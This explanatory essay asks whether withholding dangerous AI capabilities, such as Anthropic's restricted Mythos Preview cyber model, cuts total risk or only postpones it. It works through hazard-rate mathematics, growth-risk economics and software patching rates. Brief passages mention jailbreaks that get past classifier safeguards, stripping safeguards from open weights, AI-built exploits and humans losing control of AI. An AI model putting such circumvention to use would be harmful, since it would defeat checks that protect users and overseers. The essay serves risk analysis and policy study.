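# When Delaying Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Lowers Total Risk and When It Only Postpones It

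## What is postponed, and how total risk is measured

Delaying access to a dangerous AI capability means that a developer or government temporarily withholds it from everyone or from part of the public because attackers could use it. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model only to a group of companies and software foundations, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

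Others expected the same. Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post the same day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that the rival company OpenAI had stronger models "on the near horizon". The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that month that comparable models were probably not far behind.

Willison acknowledged that calling your own model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he still thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade. A sceptic can reply that after a delay of some months, attackers will get the same tool and do the same damage. Which view is right depends on who actually has to wait and how risk is added up over time.

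### Four kinds of delay

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it harmfully, causing an initial harm and then wider damage. Holding a capability back means intervening at one of the first two links.

The simplest way to delay access is to withhold a finished model altogether. Everyone outside the company has to wait, including both attackers and defenders, while the company's staff can keep using the model. Outsiders cannot use it to check their own software, so they can prepare only for what the developer chooses to tell them.

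Under managed access, the developer gives the model to chosen or vetted users first. Project Glasswing had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic worried most about the step from finding a flaw to building a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this ability as a primary reason for the restricted rollout. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, the company's previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Managed access is meant to delay only attackers, but it also delays every defender who is not on the list. Those defenders still receive the repairs that the listed organisations make.

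A developer can also release the model to everyone with safeguards that hold for a time, either by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by adding classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Ordinary users get access immediately, but attackers have to wait until somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Some defenders wait as well, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for such defenders into three access tiers that give qualifying security professionals less restrictive classifiers.

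Safeguards and managed access both depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, or parameters, the large file of numbers that makes up the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published that file, so anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it. Bernardi and colleagues report that small teams with the weights can remove safeguards cheaply, and that the company Mistral releases some of its models without any. They also list benefits of publishing weights, such as outside scrutiny and a wider spread of decision-making power. But once anyone publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, other companies can no longer delay access to that capability. A leak has the same effect. Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request, and a week later somebody had put it online.

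Slowing development is a different kind of delay, because the capability does not yet exist for anyone. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to put off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines several of the group's options: a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that companies do their AI research with models nine months old, and a cap on the monthly risk each company may create. Slowing development makes everyone wait, including the developer, but only if rivals slow down too. Gan reports the group's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

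### The hazard rate and the area under its curve

Researchers compare risk with and without a delay by using the hazard rate, a measure from survival analysis. It is the chance per unit of time that a given harm occurs, provided it has not occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the chance that the harm happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the harm has not already happened.

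When the hazard changes over time, the sum becomes an integral. Write λ(u) for the hazard rate at time u, and S(t) for the chance that the harm has still not happened by time t. Then

S(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du )

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, up to time t. The chance of getting that far unharmed depends only on this area. A hazard of 2 percent a month for six months gives the same area as 1 percent a month for twelve, so both leave the same chance of survival. An area in 2028 also counts as much as an equal one in 2026.

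*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to catastrophes that end civilisation. Civilisation has some chance of surviving forever only if the total area is finite, which roughly means that the hazard must eventually fall towards zero. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, however low, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

The height of the curve depends partly on how many people hold the capability. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a society in which a number of actors could each use a civilisation-ending technology. Suppose that a constant number of actors would give the society even odds of lasting 600 years. If the number instead grows by just 1 percent a year from that level, the 600 years falls to about 190. The area under the curve that brings the odds down to one half is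 ln 2, or about 0.69, in both cases, but it accumulates about three times as fast when the number of actors grows.

The area under the hazard curve, or cumulative hazard, is not proportional to the probability of harm once the risk is large. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means an 11 percent chance of harm, and one of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. Removing 0.10 lowers the first chance to 2 percent but the second only to about 72 percent. A delay that removes a fixed amount of hazard therefore looks far more effective to people who think the danger is small to begin with.

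### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

Total risk can mean two things. For a harm that can happen only once, it is the chance that the harm ever occurs during the period considered. The biotechnology model uses this measure because it stops at the first use of a civilisation-ending technology.

Most cybercrime is different, in that attacks happen every day and society keeps functioning. Its total risk is the expected number of incidents each month times the average damage per incident, added up over all months. Anthropic has estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, while warning that the figure is uncertain.

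A delay can lower one of these totals and leave the other unchanged. Suppose a head start lets the makers of operating systems and browsers fix the flaws through which a single attack could disable millions of machines at once. The chance of that disaster falls, but thieves still break into small firms with stolen passwords as often as before. If they cause most of the yearly damage, the yearly total hardly changes. The reverse can also happen. Small firms might use the time to install updates, which reduces everyday theft, while a foreign intelligence service that already has a comparable tool is just as likely as before to cripple a power grid.

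A delay can affect the two totals very differently, even for a single type of incident. If five serious incidents are expected over some period and they occur independently, the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. A delay that lowers the expected number to three cuts the expected damage by 40 percent, but the chance of at least one incident only falls to 95 percent. The delay would therefore seem nearly useless to someone who only asked whether a serious attack will happen, even though it prevents a large share of the expected losses.

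The choice also affects how much it makes sense to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a single, final catastrophe, and in their model a richer society will give up a larger share of its consumption to avoid the danger. They contrast this with work by the economists Martin and Pindyck, who treat catastrophes as partial cuts in consumption. In that setting, the share people will sacrifice doesn't change as they get richer.

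### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates while the world stays in a given condition. The standard example, as in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid collision, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect asteroids. Step risk is the one-off danger of moving from one condition to another. Toby Ord called it transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), which is now the more common name. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a set of slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of research at a frontier virology laboratory, where the danger comes from doing the work.

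A state risk grows the longer the dangerous condition lasts, which is a reason to leave it as soon as possible. Waiting does not by itself change a transition risk. The economist Chad Jones has compared risky technological development to Russian roulette. In that game, pulling the trigger next year is no safer than pulling it today. The odds improve only if the player refuses to pull it or finds a way to remove the bullet first.

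Several recent models of AI development put both into one formula. If F is the capability of the most advanced model, the hazard rate is

λ = h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt

before any allowance for safety research. The term h(F) is the state risk per month spent at capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. Add this up over time and the second term becomes an integral over F alone, since the speed dF/dt cancels out. Whether developers climb from one level to another in one year or in three, the transition risk is the same. The state risk grows with every extra month.

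*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and Gan's paper both use a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* divides the corresponding cumulative hazard of 1.39 equally between state and transition risk, about 0.69 each. If the same increase in capability takes twice as long, with no more safety knowledge at any level than before, the transition risk stays the same and the state risk doubles. The total hazard rises to 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent.

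People who want to slow down want to use the extra months for safety research, and in the same model one year of that research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Gan cautions that nobody has measured how much protection such research provides. The 75 percent is also a judgment by the AI Futures Project rather than an estimate from data. It covers humans losing control of AI, not attackers misusing it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same figure, also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the final level of capability.

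Misuse involves both kinds of risk. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible transition, and each month afterwards that attackers can run the model against unpatched software adds state risk. State risk also existed before the model did. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and anyone who had noticed the flaw earlier could have crashed machines remotely.

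Researchers disagree about how dangerous the world is during a delay. Bostrom judged the state risks of the time before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of building it, so on his view waiting adds little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars and see no sign of other civilisations spreading, so something must stop nearly all of them. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, since the AI would spread through space and be visible. Other dangers, possibly earlier ones, would then deserve more worry than Bostrom gave them. The argument rests on contested reasoning about what observers should expect to see, and it matters more for a delay of decades than for one of six months, because even a 10 percent chance of disaster per century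 comes to only about 0.05 percent in half a year.

### Shrinking the area or sliding it

These tools let us restate the sceptic's complaint about Project Glasswing as a precise question that applies to any delay. Does the delay reduce the area under the hazard curve, or does it only move the same area later in time?

In an invented example, a company releases a model that lets attackers do something new, and the hazard of a disastrous attack is 2 percent a month for the ten months defenders take to catch up. The area under the hazard curve is 0.20, and the chance of disaster is 18 percent. If the company delays release by six months but defenders start work only on the day of release, the same ten dangerous months begin half a year later and the chance is still 18 percent. If defenders use the delay to shorten the dangerous period to seven months, the area falls to 0.14 and the chance to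 13 percent.

A delay that only postpones risk can appear to lower it if the risk is measured too early. Twelve months after the original release date, the company that did not wait has been through all ten dangerous months, and its total chance of disaster is 18 percent. The company that waited six months, and whose defenders did nothing in the meantime, has been through only six of them. Its chance of disaster so far is 11 percent, so the delay appears to have cut the risk by more than a third. Four months later, it has been through all ten months too, and its total has also reached 18 percent.

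## When moving the date changes the total

Anyone who says that a restricted release like Project Glasswing only postpones the damage relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers will get the capability eventually, whatever its first developer does.
2. Once they have it, the danger runs a certain course, usually high at first and lower as defenders adapt.
3. That course is the same whenever it starts.
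4. A disaster in 2028 counts as much as a disaster in 2026.

If all four hold, the total risk is the same with the delay as without it.

Companies that hold models back usually accept that attackers will catch up, and Anthropic predicted this when it announced the project. The claim that the danger runs a course assumes little, because even a constant danger has a course. Whether a late disaster counts as much as an early one is a question of values. People who get two more years of ordinary life before a disaster have gained something, and someone could support a delay for that reason alone, but the delay doesn't make the disaster less likely. The remaining assumption is that the danger runs the same course whenever it starts, which is an assumption about what the hazard rate depends on.

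Suppose attackers get the capability on date R, and the hazard rate s years later is g(s), a function of nothing but the time since release. The area under the hazard curve is then

∫ g(t − R) dt, from t = R onwards = ∫ g(s) ds, from s = 0 onwards

and R has dropped out of the right-hand side. Suppose instead that the hazard depends on the calendar. At date t it is c(t) if attackers have the capability by then, and zero if they do not. The area is now

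∫ c(t) dt, from t = R onwards

so a delay of D years removes the part of the curve between R and R + D, and that part never comes back.

### One capability on three schedules

Suppose a hypothetical capability gives attackers a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster in one year, 3 percent in the next, 1 percent in the third, and none after that. The chance of avoiding disaster for all three years is 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 0.903, so the total risk is 9.7 percent. If the yearly figures depend on the time since release rather than the calendar year, the total is the same whether release comes in 2026, 2027 or 2040. This would happen if defenders learned only from attacks. For example, a hospital that buys new security only after someone breaks into a similar hospital gains no protection from an extra year before release.

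Now suppose defences improve whether or not attackers have the capability, perhaps because software makers are replacing old code on a fixed schedule. The same figures then belong to calendar years, with 6 percent for 2026, 3 percent for 2027 and 1 percent for 2028. Releasing at the start of 2027 instead of 2026 avoids the 6 percent risk, and the total falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or 4.0 percent. A two-year delay lowers it to 1 percent.

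Most real cases probably fall between these two. If defenders make half as much progress in a year of waiting as in a year under attack, a one-year delay removes half of the first year's danger, and the total is 6.9 percent. Measuring how fast defenders work before an attack would show where a given capability falls.

On the last schedule nothing improves, and the hazard is 3 percent a year for as long as attackers have the capability. Over ten years, the risk of disaster is 26.3 percent without a delay and 24.0 percent with a one-year delay. Ten years is again too short a period to count, since the second figure covers nine dangerous years and the first covers ten. Over fifty years the figures are 78.2 and 77.5 percent, and over a century 95.2 and 95.1. The gap closes because disaster is nearly certain eventually, with or without the delay. The delay only makes it come a year later on average.

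### Counting risk by level of technology

The hazard can also depend on what people are able to do rather than on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model existential risk this way, and in the simplest version of their model, faster technological progress lowers the total risk or at worst leaves it unchanged.

They write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The hazard is always above zero, and A keeps rising without limit. A single level covers dangerous and protective abilities together, for example a widespread ability to engineer pathogens along with the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines. The hazard goes up when the inventions of a period do more harm than good on balance, and down when they do more good. The total area under the hazard curve, which they call cumulative risk, is

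X = ∫ δ(A) dt

over all future time. Since technology passes through each level exactly once, one can add up the same area level by level instead of year by year. Write Ȧ for the speed at which technology is rising when it passes level A. Then 1/Ȧ is the time it spends per unit of technology, and

X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

over all levels from today's upwards. A driver on a road under a crumbling cliff is in a similar position. The risk on each stretch is the rate at which rocks fall there times the minutes the driver spends there, so driving faster lowers the total even though the worst stretch comes up sooner.

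Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology has to pass through three stages with hazards of 1, 4 and 1 percent a year, after which the hazard is close to zero. At ten years a stage, the area under the hazard curve is 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe is 45 percent. If people rush through the first stage in five years, the area falls to 0.55 and the chance to 42 percent. Ten years in, though, the rush looks like a mistake, because the people who rushed have run a 22 percent risk, compared with 9.5 percent for those who did not. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility that the apparent danger of faster growth is an illusion of this kind.

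If the hazard never falls towards zero quickly enough, the area under the hazard curve is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference to the chance of survival, though a permanent one may make the area finite. Stopping progress for good is the only choice that always leads to catastrophe in this model, because the hazard then stays constant above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of dangerous biotechnology again, and enough repetitions of the century would presumably end in catastrophe.

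One reader, in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objected that a society at the foot of a high "risk mountain" might do better to stay there than to climb it. The model rules this out over an endless future. The reader has a point over any finite period, because a constant hazard of 0.001 percent a year means an average wait of 100,000 years for a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept a version of this, noting that where a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, faster progress can bring it forward and shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

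### Steps that are as dangerous next year as today

The result depends on the danger coming from living at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let it come from the act of developing new technology, which is transition risk. Without any safety policy, their hazard rate is

δ = c · A^α · Ȧ^ζ

where c and α are constants that set how dangerous technology is at each level, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of development. Adding up over levels again multiplies this by 1/Ȧ, which leaves

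X = ∫ c · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, the last factor is 1, so speed has no effect on the total. This is Jones's "Russian roulette" case, in which only refusing to run the experiments lowers it.

If ζ is greater than 1, experiments that run side by side are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence, so slowing down lowers total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each stretch of technology. If ζ is below 1, the effect reverses, and with ζ = ½ the same doubling cuts the risk by about 29 percent. The mathematics does not determine ζ. It could be above 1 if, for example, a few inspectors had to watch every laboratory and could not keep up with several dangerous projects at once.

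A safety policy can shift these conditions. If the same effort protects against several experiments at once, a society that runs them together needs to make that effort only once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way because it covers every laboratory in the region, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. When safety effort is shared like this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can lower transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, provided society is already making sacrifices for safety. They present this as a limited lesson from one model.

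The December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper treats both kinds of risk together and concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes their statement that faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1). It nevertheless tells executives that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. The 2024 version of the paper explicitly warns against such a reading, stating that its result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies and that much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from making strict regulation arrive sooner.

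### When protection runs on its own schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which their own conclusion fails. They let the hazard depend on two things, the level of technology A and a second quantity x, which stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes:

δ = A · x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

More advanced technology is always more dangerous here, and x falls over time on a schedule that does not depend on how fast technology grows. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster growth, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2), and the area under it is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1.

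At k = ½ the area is 2, and the chance of a catastrophe is 86 percent. Speeding technology up to k = ¾ doubles the area to 4 and raises the chance to 98 percent. From k = 1 upwards the area is infinite, so catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the step from k below 1 to k above 1, where faster technology removes any chance of survival. Stopping technology at its starting level, k = 0, gives an area of 1 and a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, which is still terrible but the lowest of these figures. Stopping made survival impossible in the model with technology alone, but it leaves a chance of survival here because the world becomes safer while technology stands still.

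Withholding a single capability can work in the same way. Let A stand for what attackers can do with the capability, and x for the share of the danger that remains after defenders act. If x keeps falling while the developer withholds the model, attackers will eventually use the same tool against better defenses. The earlier calendar-year schedule was a simple case, with x falling to half its initial value after one year and to a sixth after two.

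The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly the hazard falls. If defences halve the hazard every h years regardless of release, a delay of D years multiplies the remaining area under the hazard curve by 2^(−D/h). A six-month delay then removes half of the area if the hazard halves every six months, 29 percent if it halves every year, and only 7 percent if it halves every five years. These percentages don't depend on how dangerous the capability was to begin with.

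Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the opposite case in their slides while making a different point. If x depends only on A, the hazard again depends only on A, as in the original model. For a withheld AI model, this means that defenders act on a threat only once attackers can already carry it out, so a delay doesn't help the defenders.

Defenders may also need the withheld capability. If running the new model on old software is the best way to find its flaws, withholding the model from everyone slows the fall in x as well as the rise in A. Project Glasswing is an attempt to separate these effects. The listed organisations use the model to find and repair flaws, so x can fall while most attackers still lack the capability.

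Gan works through a similar separation for AI development, where the danger is loss of control rather than misuse. In one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, using any spare computing power for more safety research. It has computing power to spare because its supply keeps growing during the wait. In Gan's scenario the supply quadruples in a year, so research that would have taken half of the company's computing power takes only an eighth if the company starts a year late. Because nobody knows how productive safety research is, Gan works out the lowest productivity at which the plan can guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on the delay. At that productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. Both figures rest on the AI Futures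 Project's judgments. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, whether the extra knowledge outweighs the extra months of state risk depends on the hazard and the productivity of safety research, not on people's preferences.

### Does the danger ever fall?

The results of all these calculations depend on whether the hazard eventually drops towards zero. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it learns to use the laws of nature for destruction, and that it then either learns to limit itself or dies. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity is in such a period now, and that existential risk is high but will become permanently very low if humanity survives.

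Arguments about the long-term future rely heavily on the hypothesis, but the philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that its supporters have mostly assumed it. To show how much depends on it, he uses a model by Toby Ord in which the risk r is the same every century and each century of human life has the same value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows that in this model halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one century.

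This is the constant-hazard schedule again, in centuries instead of years. Reducing the danger for a while gains some time, but the danger then returns to its earlier level. Gaining more than that requires a large and lasting reduction. Even if the risk dropped from 20 percent a century to 1 percent and stayed there, the chance of lasting another thousand centuries would be about 0.004 percent.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall too weak. According to an online *Summary* of the later paper, he examines the idea that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, which Bostrom, Ord and Sagan all suggest, and notes that nobody has stated it precisely. He tries two ways of making it precise, and neither persuades him. He also examines Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft on growth and risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the draft's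 basic idea as the possibility that people would spend far more on safety technology if they were rich enough. One commenter under the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, without having checked, that the conclusion depended mostly on two assumptions, that safety research cuts risk exponentially and that it does so fast. In the same debate Thorstad wrote that nobody could reach high enough confidence in the time of perils hypothesis from a general prior, and that it needed an argument.

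Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept the complaint. They write in their paper that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis "without strong defense", and in their slides that it has received surprisingly little defence given its importance. They also note that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft, and believe the current model withstands his criticism.

Their answer is to derive the fall in risk from an economic choice. Technology A sets how much people could consume, and x is now the fraction they do consume, with the rest going to safety. The hazard rate is

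δ = c · A^α · x^β

with β larger than α, which means that a society that keeps its consumption steady and spends all its gains on safety can lower the hazard. A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, so the hazard rises. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, and at some point the planner starts sacrificing consumption. The hazard then falls. The authors call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economic idea that pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries become richer.

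This argument answers the charge that there was none, but whether the hazard will fall depends on assumptions that the model does not test. If the benefit of extra consumption fades too slowly (γ at or below 1), the hazard does not fall fast enough, and survival is impossible even under the best policy. If β is not larger than α, only a collapse in consumption can prevent a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments are far from the best policy even by conventional standards. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters to produce a clear picture, and they took today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year from Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics.

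In the simulation, if the chance of long-term survival is 65 percent, instantly advancing technology by ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small change in total risk, even though the assumptions favour growth.

Other economists' models have no such fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a section on a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. There, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by the same amount each year, and faster growth raises it by more.

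### From civilisation to a single capability

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model concerns technology as a whole and catastrophes that end civilisation, over an unlimited future. Their conclusion covers faster or slower movement along one fixed path, where the timing of every invention shifts by the same proportion. They note that people can often speed up or delay particular technologies, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall speed. A company that holds back one model is doing something closer to this selective approach, so neither the company nor its critics can use the general result to support their case.

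Trammell and Aschenbrenner briefly consider the case in their model closest to a held-back release, in which technology sits at a different level for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. The change in cumulative risk is the difference between the two hazard rates multiplied by how long the difference lasts. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent a month with a new capability in attackers' hands and 0.5 percent without it. A six-month delay then lowers cumulative risk by 0.09, provided the world is as well prepared on the day of release as it would have been after six months of attacks. If defenders are no further along than when the delay began, the same dangerous months begin later and the reduction disappears.

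The wealth effect does not carry over to a six-month delay, because at the simulation's growth rate of 2 percent a year people become only 1 percent richer, which will hardly change what they are willing to spend on safety. But expectations might matter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that merely expecting faster growth makes a planner more careful today, because a better future is worth more protection. Defenders who know when a dangerous capability will arrive also have a reason to prepare that they would lack without warning, though their reason is the coming danger rather than a better future.

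The same method of adding up the total works for harms that recur, such as everyday cybercrime, but a constant rate gives a different result. A constant chance of a single final disaster makes the disaster certain eventually, so a year's delay doesn't change the total. If a capability lets criminals steal an extra $1 billion every year from the day they get it, a year's delay permanently prevents $1 billion of theft. This benefit is lost only if the thefts would stop a fixed number of years after release, because then the last year of theft also comes a year later. The result again depends on whether the end of the danger is tied to the release or to the calendar, for instance because the makers of the vulnerable software plan to retire it in 2030.

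## Defences that improve while access is held back

A delay can lower total risk mainly by giving defenders time to repair vulnerable software, which software makers do far more often than retire it. When a company builds an AI model that can find software flaws, the programs people use already contain some that it could detect. If defenders fix some of these before attackers get a comparable model, attackers have fewer ways in from then on.

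### A stock that repairs drain and new code refills

Let N be the number of flaws that attackers could exploit with the withheld tool, in software that people are running. Programmers add i new flaws a month, and defenders close a fraction r of the stock each month. Then

dN/dt = i − r·N

and after t months, starting from N₀ flaws,

N(t) = i/r + (N₀ − i/r) · e^(−rt)

The repair rate r is easier to picture as a half-life, h = ln 2 / r, which is the time defenders need to close half of the stock of flaws. If nobody adds new flaws, defenders close a share 1 − 2^(−W/h) of the stock in a window of W months. Suppose attackers get the tool four months after defenders do. By then, defenders will have closed about 37 percent of the flaws if the half-life is six months, and about 94 percent if it is one month.

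New flaws lower these figures a little. If there are 1,000 flaws at the start and programmers add 20 a month, the slow defenders have 694 left after four months and the fast defenders have 90.

The stock of flaws eventually settles at i/r, where i is the number of new flaws added each month and r is the fraction repaired each month. At that level, repairs only keep pace with new mistakes. Old software that people have maintained for years may already be near it. For example, a stock of 1,000 flaws with a half-life of six months stays at 1,000 if programmers add about 116 a month, so a delay of any length leaves attackers with just as many flaws as before. The stock shrinks only if defenders repair faster during the delay than they did before it, or if programmers make fewer mistakes. Giving defenders the withheld model could do both, since they can also run it on new code before shipping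 it.

Reducing the number of remaining flaws cuts everyday crime more readily than it prevents a single disaster. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw. A gang that profits from every flaw it finds can expect to find ten if there are 1,000 flaws, about six if 630 remain, and fewer than one if 62 remain. But a group that needs only one flaw to cause a disaster still has a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one among 630, and a 46 percent chance among 62.

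### From discovery to installation

A software flaw is closed only when the people who run the software have installed a fix. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, reproduce it, judge its severity and report it to the maintainers, who then have to write, test and publish a patch.

AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than the steps that follow. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can check, report and patch them. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report, though it skips some of these steps when maintainers prefer the raw findings. Maintainers then take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some have asked Anthropic to send its reports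 more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws, though many had been reported only weeks before.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to update. If someone finds a flaw on the first day of a four-month window, the 90-day deadline falls a month before the window closes, whether or not a patch exists.

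Repairs in ordinary companies take longer. In October 2026, *AI makes finding open source flaws easier, so why fixing them remains hard* (Kumari, 2026) described a report by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat that cites two studies of repair times. One found that companies took 54.81 days on average to fix serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them. If repairs follow the exponential pattern of the model above, companies would fix about 89 percent of these flaws within four months. The other study found a half-life of 358 days for flaws in components that companies take from third parties. At that rate, companies would fix only 21 percent of the existing flaws in four months and would need almost four years to fix 94 percent.

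The component's maintainers may have published a fix long before, but each company still has to work out which of its systems contain the component, sometimes buried inside another component, then test the new version and install it. IBM and Red Hat estimated that a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that many Java programs use to exchange data, might require fixing about 285,000 applications. The work would take 5.7 million engineering hours, or 20 hours per application, and cost $712.5 million.

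The slowest stage limits how fast defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 500 real flaws a month, reviewers can check 200, and maintainers can patch 80. Defenders then fix at most 80 a month, and a model that finds 1,000 would only lengthen the queue. Shortening one delay also helps little when a later one is much longer. If maintainers wrote patches in one day instead of two weeks, users would get them 13 days sooner, but that would make little difference at companies that take a year to install half of them.

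Publishing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian news report, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, that AI is shortening the time between a patch and a working attack. According to the report, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found signs that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could use Firefox patches to attack older versions. Users are then in more danger after a patch is released than before, until they install it.

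Browser makers are in a better position than most because they can send updates straight to their users. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), of Firefox's security team, reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has released new versions on a faster cycle since September. Mozilla also keeps the details of repaired flaws private until most users have the update. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that AI bug-finding favours defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

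### Whether the stock ever runs down

The model assumes that finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this. If a program has so many flaws that defenders and attackers rarely find the same one, fixing the ones defenders find barely helps.

Rescorla asked when it pays to publish a flaw along with its fix. Publication leads to attacks on everyone who has not yet installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is a chance p that an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost C_priv, before the public learns of it and the public attacks follow anyway. Publishing therefore lowers the expected cost only if

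p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost a fifth as much as the public ones, p has to exceed 83 percent.

To estimate p, Rescorla measured how quickly the supply of undiscovered flaws in existing software was shrinking. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database and looked for a falling rate of discovery, which would suggest that few were left. In four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), he found no statistically reliable fall. He then grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even when he analysed all the data in a way he knew exaggerated the decline, the half-life was about two and a half years, although elsewhere in the paper he gives three and a half. At the shorter half-life, a four-month window removes about 9 percent of the remaining flaws.

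Rescorla warned that the database was in bad shape. It often did not record which version of a program had introduced a flaw. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by tracing each flaw through OpenBSD's source code. They studied 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the code at the start of that period.

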